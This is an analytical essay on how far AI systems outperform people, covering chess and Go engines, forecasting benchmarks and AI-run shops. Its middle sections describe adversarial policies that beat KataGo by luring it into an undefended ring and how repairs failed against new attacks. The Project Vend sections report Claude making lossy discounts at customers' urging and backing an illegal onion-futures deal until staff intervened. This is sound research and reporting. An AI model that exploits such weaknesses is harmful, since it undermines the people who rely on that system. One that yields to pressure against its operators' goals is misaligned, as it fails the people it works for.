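According to one Lichess contributor, giving Stockfish these tables now improves its rating by less than five Elo points. A player rated five points above his opponent scores about 50.7%, or seven points above an even score in 1,000 games. If the figure is right, Stockfish makes few mistakes that change the result in the endings it reaches. But a rating reflects only the points lost through errors, so Stockfish could still make many errors in endings that rarely come up. The games used for the figure also began from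 specially chosen openings.

With more pieces on the board, pairs of games can reveal errors without a table. The Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from unbalanced openings, and each engine plays both sides of each opening. With perfect play, both games would have the same result, either two draws or two wins for the same colour, and the engines would score a point each. If one engine scores 1½ and the other ½, a player must have lost a drawn position or failed to win a won one. The Lichess contributors say that such scores still occur, so the best engines still make mistakes. But the method needs a second engine of similar strength, and it doesn't show a human spectator which move was the mistake.

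### Single moves in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that professional commentators first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won. In the fourth game, AlphaGo did not anticipate Lee's 78th move, replied badly and lost.

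Observers who trusted their first reaction to AlphaGo's move 37 were wrong, as we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. Move 78 was Lee's, so it doesn't by itself show that AlphaGo chose badly. To show that AlphaGo was not instrumentally efficient relative to a particular person, that person would have to name a better reply to move 78 than AlphaGo's.

Even the best human players no longer expect to beat top programs without a handicap. Before a match in July 2026 against KataGo, the strongest Go program anyone can download, the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo called winning on equal terms "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He started each game with two extra stones and won two of the three. Computer analysis valued the extra stones at 18.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin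 won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo outplayed him even in the games he won, making up about 14 points in one and 7 in the other.

That doesn't rule out an occasional better move. In the second game, Shin had to choose between connecting his stones and cutting through a large group of KataGo's. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, KataGo calculated that cutting gave him a lower chance of winning. He cut on his 102nd move, won the fight and then the game. He might also have won by connecting, so the win doesn't show which move was better. We could have two copies of KataGo play on from each move, but Shin had to play the rest of the game himself, and he said he wouldn't have cut if he had been short of time.

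The estimates have the same problem. The analysis gave Shin a 99% chance of winning the third game before it began, yet many experts had said that a single win in the match would be a success. KataGo learns to estimate chances by playing against itself, so 99% is the chance that a player as good as KataGo would win with the extra stones. Anybody could have predicted that this was far too high for Shin. Shin also said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A human teacher might take such risks against a weaker opponent with a head start, setting traps that he would never set for an equal. If this would win more often, people can already suggest an improvement to KataGo's policy in handicap games.

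### A weak strategy that beats a strong program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, whether or not it played good Go. The adversary trained on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run that network on any position but could not see its internal workings.

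Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo didn't search ahead, and a simple rule about passing stopped it completely.

So they trained another adversary against the version with that rule. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it. Researchers measure KataGo's effort in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and the adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

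The adversary loses to amateurs, so it doesn't win by out-calculating KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses only shortly before it loses the ring, often one move before. So the epistemic claim fails in the same positions as the instrumental one. KataGo makes the wrong moves there because its estimates of the resulting positions are wrong.

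People can also use the adversary's method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of its games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones, a head start that would let a professional beat any opponent. Other players have used this kind of attack against several other strong Go programs.

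A policy that beats an agent isn't necessarily better than the agent's own, since KataGo would play worse if it copied the adversary. But anyone can see from the attack how KataGo could improve. It should play as it does now, but protect the ring when an opponent starts to surround it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily teach novices to defend against the attack. KataGo was therefore not instrumentally efficient relative to a novice who had learned this defense, although that novice couldn't suggest a better move in almost any other position.

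How much this weakness matters depends on KataGo's opponents. If one opponent in 10,000 knows the method and wins 97% of the time, a perfect repair would raise KataGo's overall winning rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the weakness would hardly affect its rating. But if opponents can choose whether to use the method and have something to gain by winning, it could soon decide most of the games.

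### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested three broader defences. The first was KataGo's own, with more than twice as much of this training. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program trained with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the old design. The table gives the best results against each version at a high number of visits. The figure for December 2023 comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research group behind most of this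 work.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on but failed against new ones, even though most of the new ones were rings of a slightly different shape, which a human would find about as easy to defend against. The rows don't show that KataGo got worse between 2023 and 2024, because they come from different adversaries with different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games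 at 512 visits, which is enough for superhuman play, but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is the cause. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same habits, so if neither copy ever attacks a ring, neither gets the feedback that would show it can't defend one. The repairs supply some of the missing experience, but the attacker can always look for a case that the training didn't cover.

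Searching for attacks takes a lot of computing, though. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries used 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully safe, and they propose ways to generate attacks with less computing. The newest network they tested was KataGo's from May 2024, so their results don't show how the 2026 version would do.

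### People who needed a machine to find the flaw

KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have used it to practise and to analyze their games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weaknesses before they did. They found the ring attack by running a program that used the equivalent of over 2,200 days on one graphics processor, about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training.

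This makes it hard to say whether KataGo was efficient relative to people in 2021. No human could name a better policy, so by Yudkowsky's definition it may have been. Yet the better policy was simple enough for a novice to follow. Once Wang and colleagues published the games, KataGo stopped being efficient relative to anybody who read about them, even though KataGo itself hadn't changed. So if nobody finds a better plan for several years, that is evidence only about the people who looked and the tools they used. Arbital's claim about modern chess engines allows for this, since it is only that we can't find their flaws "without machine assistance".

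Machines also correct other machines in ways no human could have suggested. Katagobooks.org publishes KataGo's analysis of openings on a small nine-by-nine board. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the lines rated as draws had stayed the same since the 2024 edition, but that the ratings of some other variations had changed widely. An observer with more computing power could improve on KataGo's choices in those variations, but a person relying on the older edition and their own judgement could not have known which ratings to distrust.

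People can learn from the machines as well as beat them. In a chess study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, four grandmasters saw how AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, handled unfamiliar positions, and then solved more positions of the same kind than they had before. Four players are too few to say how much of the gain came from practice. In the second game of his match, Shin played a sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, and the sequence was of a type that programs introduced to Go. The professional Park Jung-sang told the Korean press that without ten years of training with AI, humans would have struggled even with three extra stones. An agent that stays the same may therefore become less efficient relative to people who study it, although KataGo has improved so much that the gap between it and human players has widened.

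Nobody in these studies trained an adversary against a chess engine, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Correspondence chess players have had years, strong engines and the incentive of a world title to find a trick that beats Stockfish, yet their finals keep ending in draws. This is some evidence that such a trick is hard to find, but KataGo's users could have made much the same argument before adversarial programs beat it in 2022.

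## How current AI systems forecast and how they act

KataGo can only play Go, so it can't show whether a system that forecasts well also chooses well in ordinary life. Companies have used language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, both to forecast elections and oil prices and to run small shops. The results are evidence about which ability comes first, although running a shop is a different kind of test from entering a forecasting tournament. We can't infer from these results what a far more capable agent would do, because language models aren't superhuman in general.

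### Level with the best forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. As Epoch AI points out, the answers therefore cannot have been in any model's training data. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar websites, and a program generates the other half from data such as share prices. The human benchmark is 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who answered one round of questions in July 2024.

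ForecastBench starts from the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome. If somebody says 80% and the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Because the people and the programs answered different questions, ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's own score. If the price was 70%, the market scored 0.09, so the forecaster who said 80% gets 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A score below zero beats the market. ForecastBench then converts the result to an index on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

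In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap as large as the one observed would be unsurprising between equally accurate forecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, put its lead on those questions in August at 76.6 to 75.6.

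The institute warns that its comparison with people who last forecast in 2024 gets less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the criticism seems fair.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by recruiting ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, for each tournament. They answer some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides their forecasts so that no bot can copy them. It combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual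 outcome to the Pro team's. If the Pros gave that outcome 80% and the bots 79%, the score is 100 × ln(0.79/0.80), or about −1.3.

The table gives the averages from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) and converts each one into the probability the bots would have given if the Pros had said 80%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against the Pros | Equivalent probability, if the Pros said 80% |
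|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The gap between the Pros and the bots closed within a year. In spring 2026 the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, according to Metaculus, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

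On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The entrants whose forecasts stayed closest to the right answer for longest got the most points. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat four startups that had raised over $15 million in total. One of them, Mantic, came second, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

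The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and its scoring favors a program that can revise every forecast whenever the news changes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, compares such tournaments to exhibition games. The Cup also covers only four months, so it doesn't test how well anyone forecasts years ahead.

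### Errors that somebody could have predicted

A system that matches the superforecasters isn't necessarily epistemically efficient, since an observer may still be able to predict the errors in its estimates. ForecastBench gives everyone the market price for each market question, so the simplest observer just repeats that price.

Dominus found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than the market. That comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one they saw. But ForecastBench also runs its own plain models, which scored 68.1 on the index when given the older price. Copying that price would have scored about 70.9. So anyone who saw it could have improved on those models' forecasts in advance, without knowing anything about the subject.

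Of the 527 forecasters, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat the market. Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted score at −0.022, with a 95% interval from −0.040 to −0.006. Chance alone could easily produce two such results among that many forecasters, but other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the test, so luck is a less likely explanation.

A system that relies on market prices can match a market without being able to correct it. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers. Superforecasters did better on the September 2025 decision because they were certain of a cut, while the AI's forecast wavered below 90%. That is only one decision, and a forecaster who always says 100% will eventually be wrong.

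Bot makers also know of errors in their own models. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots recalibrate their forecasts afterwards and keep them between a minimum and a maximum. Suppose a model's 95% forecasts come true only 88% of the time. Its maker can replace 95% with 88%, which removes that bias from the final forecast but not from the model.

The clearest candidate for a bias that survives such repairs is the underestimation of AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that the best human and AI forecasters have made this mistake every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics, that year. An observer who had raised all these forecasts would have done better. Some experts reply that the errors are so closely related that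 we should count them as a single error, which doesn't tell us whether to keep raising the forecasts.

### A shop whose customers saw the mistakes

In Project Vend, Anthropic tested how well its language model Claude acts by having it run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Anthropic ran the project with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in long-running jobs. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. Its instructions were to make a profit, so observers knew its goal. By Anthropic's account, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

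Several of Claude's mistakes were visible at the time. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs about $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out. It also set prices for metal cubes without checking what it had paid for them, and sold them at a loss.

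The discounts are the most informative case. Claude gave Anthropic's employees 25% off, and one of them pointed out that employees were nearly all of its customers. Claude agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. It judged correctly which plan was better once someone questioned the discounts, but still didn't carry that plan out. Arbital describes the same failure in companies, but here it occurred in a single program with no executives to protect.

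In each of these cases the observer could name a better policy without hindsight. Nobody tested those policies by running a second shop alongside the first, but a test was hardly necessary, because selling the Irn-Bru would have made about $85 that day, before delivery costs, and a discount for everybody amounts to a price cut.

Anthropic tried some of the improvements in a second phase, described in December 2025. It used newer versions of Claude, gave the shopkeeper a record of what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting. Weeks that ended in a loss became rare. Because the model, tools and rules all changed together, we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

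Anthropic also added a second copy of Claude as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credit doubled, and the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. An employee then proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price. The two AI managers were keen on the deal, but it was stopped after a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

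In the first half of 2025, forecasting bots were also losing badly to Metaculus's Pros, so phase one doesn't show that AI systems became good at forecasting before they became good at acting. The second phase and the 2026 forecasting results are a better comparison. By then the best forecasting systems were about level with elite forecasters, while ordinary employees could still talk the shopkeeper into bad deals. But the shop was harder in one respect, since Anthropic's staff enjoyed doing this and forecasting systems don't have to bargain with anyone.

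Forecasters also start with an easier task because somebody has already written the question, with a date and a rule for settling it, and organisers leave out questions that nobody could settle. Claude had to notice for itself that the fridge next door mattered. If asked how many people would pay $3 for a drink they could get free, it might well have given a good estimate.

### A shop in a simulation

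Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which every model faces the same starting conditions and can play repeatedly. In the first version, published in February 2025, the agent started with $500, paid a daily fee of $2, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. The score was its net worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs. A person who tried it once finished with $844.

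An AI system beat the human baseline at running a simulated shop more than a year before AI systems matched superforecasters. The shop baseline was a single attempt by someone with no practice, whereas superforecasters are chosen for their accuracy, so any claim about which ability came first depends on which humans the systems are compared with. Claude's worst run at the shop also ended slightly below the $500 it started with, and some runs collapsed after a model misread a delivery date and never recovered.

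A later version runs for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, against about $5,000 for its predecessor. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 and sketched what that strategy would involve. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than an actual run, but it would be easy to test, because a person or a simple program could follow the strategy in the same simulation. Models released since February may have closed part of the gap.

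### When people step in

Many agents now work on tasks that take hours while a person watches. How often that person intervenes roughly measures how often they think they have a better plan. In early 2026, Anthropic reported on its own staff's use of Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software. It found that between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

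Three interventions in a session are still a lot for an agent whose plans nobody could improve, but engineers intervene for different reasons. An engineer may step in because the agent is about to delete the wrong file, because he has changed his mind about what he wants, or because he knows something he forgot to mention. Only the first case involves a mistake the agent could have avoided with the information it had.

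The number of interruptions also depends on the user. Experienced Claude Code users let the program act without approval more often than beginners did. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%, probably because they had learned what to watch for.

The agent stops when someone intervenes, so usually nobody finds out whether the intervention was right. A company could find out by ignoring a random tenth of the interventions on tasks where a mistake would do little harm, then comparing the results. Without such a test, the numbers measure how often people name a plan they prefer in advance, not how often their plan is better.

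### The same agents forecasting and betting

Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents both forecast football World Cup results and bet on them on Polymarket, a prediction market, throughout the 39-day tournament. Its software recorded the probability each agent gave to each result and the bet that followed.

Stair AI calculated afterwards that, over 103 matches, 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. One standard rule for doing this is to stake the share (q − p)/(1 − p) of your money, where q is your probability and p is the price. An agent that gives a team a 60% chance and can buy at 50 cents would stake 20%. Identifying this better policy didn't require hindsight, because it comes from the agents' own forecasts. The calculation is also more reliable than most estimates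 of what a different decision would have led to, because a small bet has no effect on the match and little on the price.

The result is suggestive, but 68% of 56 agents is only 38. If each agent had an even chance of gaining from the change, we would expect 28 to gain, give or take about 4. The agents also all bet on the same matches, so a few surprising results could have moved many of them in the same direction. The figures come from a press release by a company that benefits when unaudited agents look unreliable.

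Stair AI also says the agents bet against the outcome their reasoning most supported in 24% of bets. Some of those bets may have been sensible. If an agent thinks France has a 60% chance of winning, but a contract that pays $1 if France wins costs 75 cents, the agent should bet against France, since it would pay 25 cents for a contract it values at 40 cents. The comparison of earnings is better evidence of a gap between estimates and actions because it takes prices into account.

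Some AI forecasters have made money by trading, which is evidence that good estimates can lead to good actions when the options are simple. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, the startup that came fifth in the Cup, had made 6% on $100,000 since June by betting on Kalshi, another prediction market, wherever its AI disagreed with the price. A developer at another startup, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

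The second record is striking but harder to interpret. Somebody who made fair bets until he had either lost his $35 or reached $1.94 million would succeed about once in 55,000 attempts. That's unlikely for any one person, but it's less unlikely that one of a large exchange's many customers would do it. FutureSearch's smaller gain of 6% covers only a few months, so it could easily be luck too. In both cases people told reporters about the results, and they also built the systems and chose how much to risk, so the profits aren't due to the AI alone.

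### Forecasting what a choice would do

Most decisions need conditional estimates, such as how much a shop will earn if it stops giving discounts, whereas betting on a match needs only the chance that a team will win. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the article appeared, and that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. They seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Experts at the institute expected them to improve gradually, but thought they were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters.

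If that's right, parity on ForecastBench overstates how useful these systems are for choosing actions, because a system can be well calibrated about what will happen but poor at predicting the effects of its own options. However, the finding is old for this field. The bots were still far behind Metaculus's Pros in mid-2025, and they caught up on ordinary questions within months.

Some of these systems may eventually do better than decision markets at distinguishing what a decision causes from what it is only correlated with. In principle, an AI forecaster can consider every combination of causes, each of which would need its own market, and estimate how the outcome changes when only the decision changes. At least one company already tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works, because nobody can observe what the other choice would have led to.

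The institute plans to get around this with Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on Civilization, in which players build a nation over thousands of simulated years. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, so they can measure the decision's effect and compare it with the AI's prediction. They could also test a model's choices directly by asking it what each of several moves would lead to, letting it choose one, and then playing out the others.
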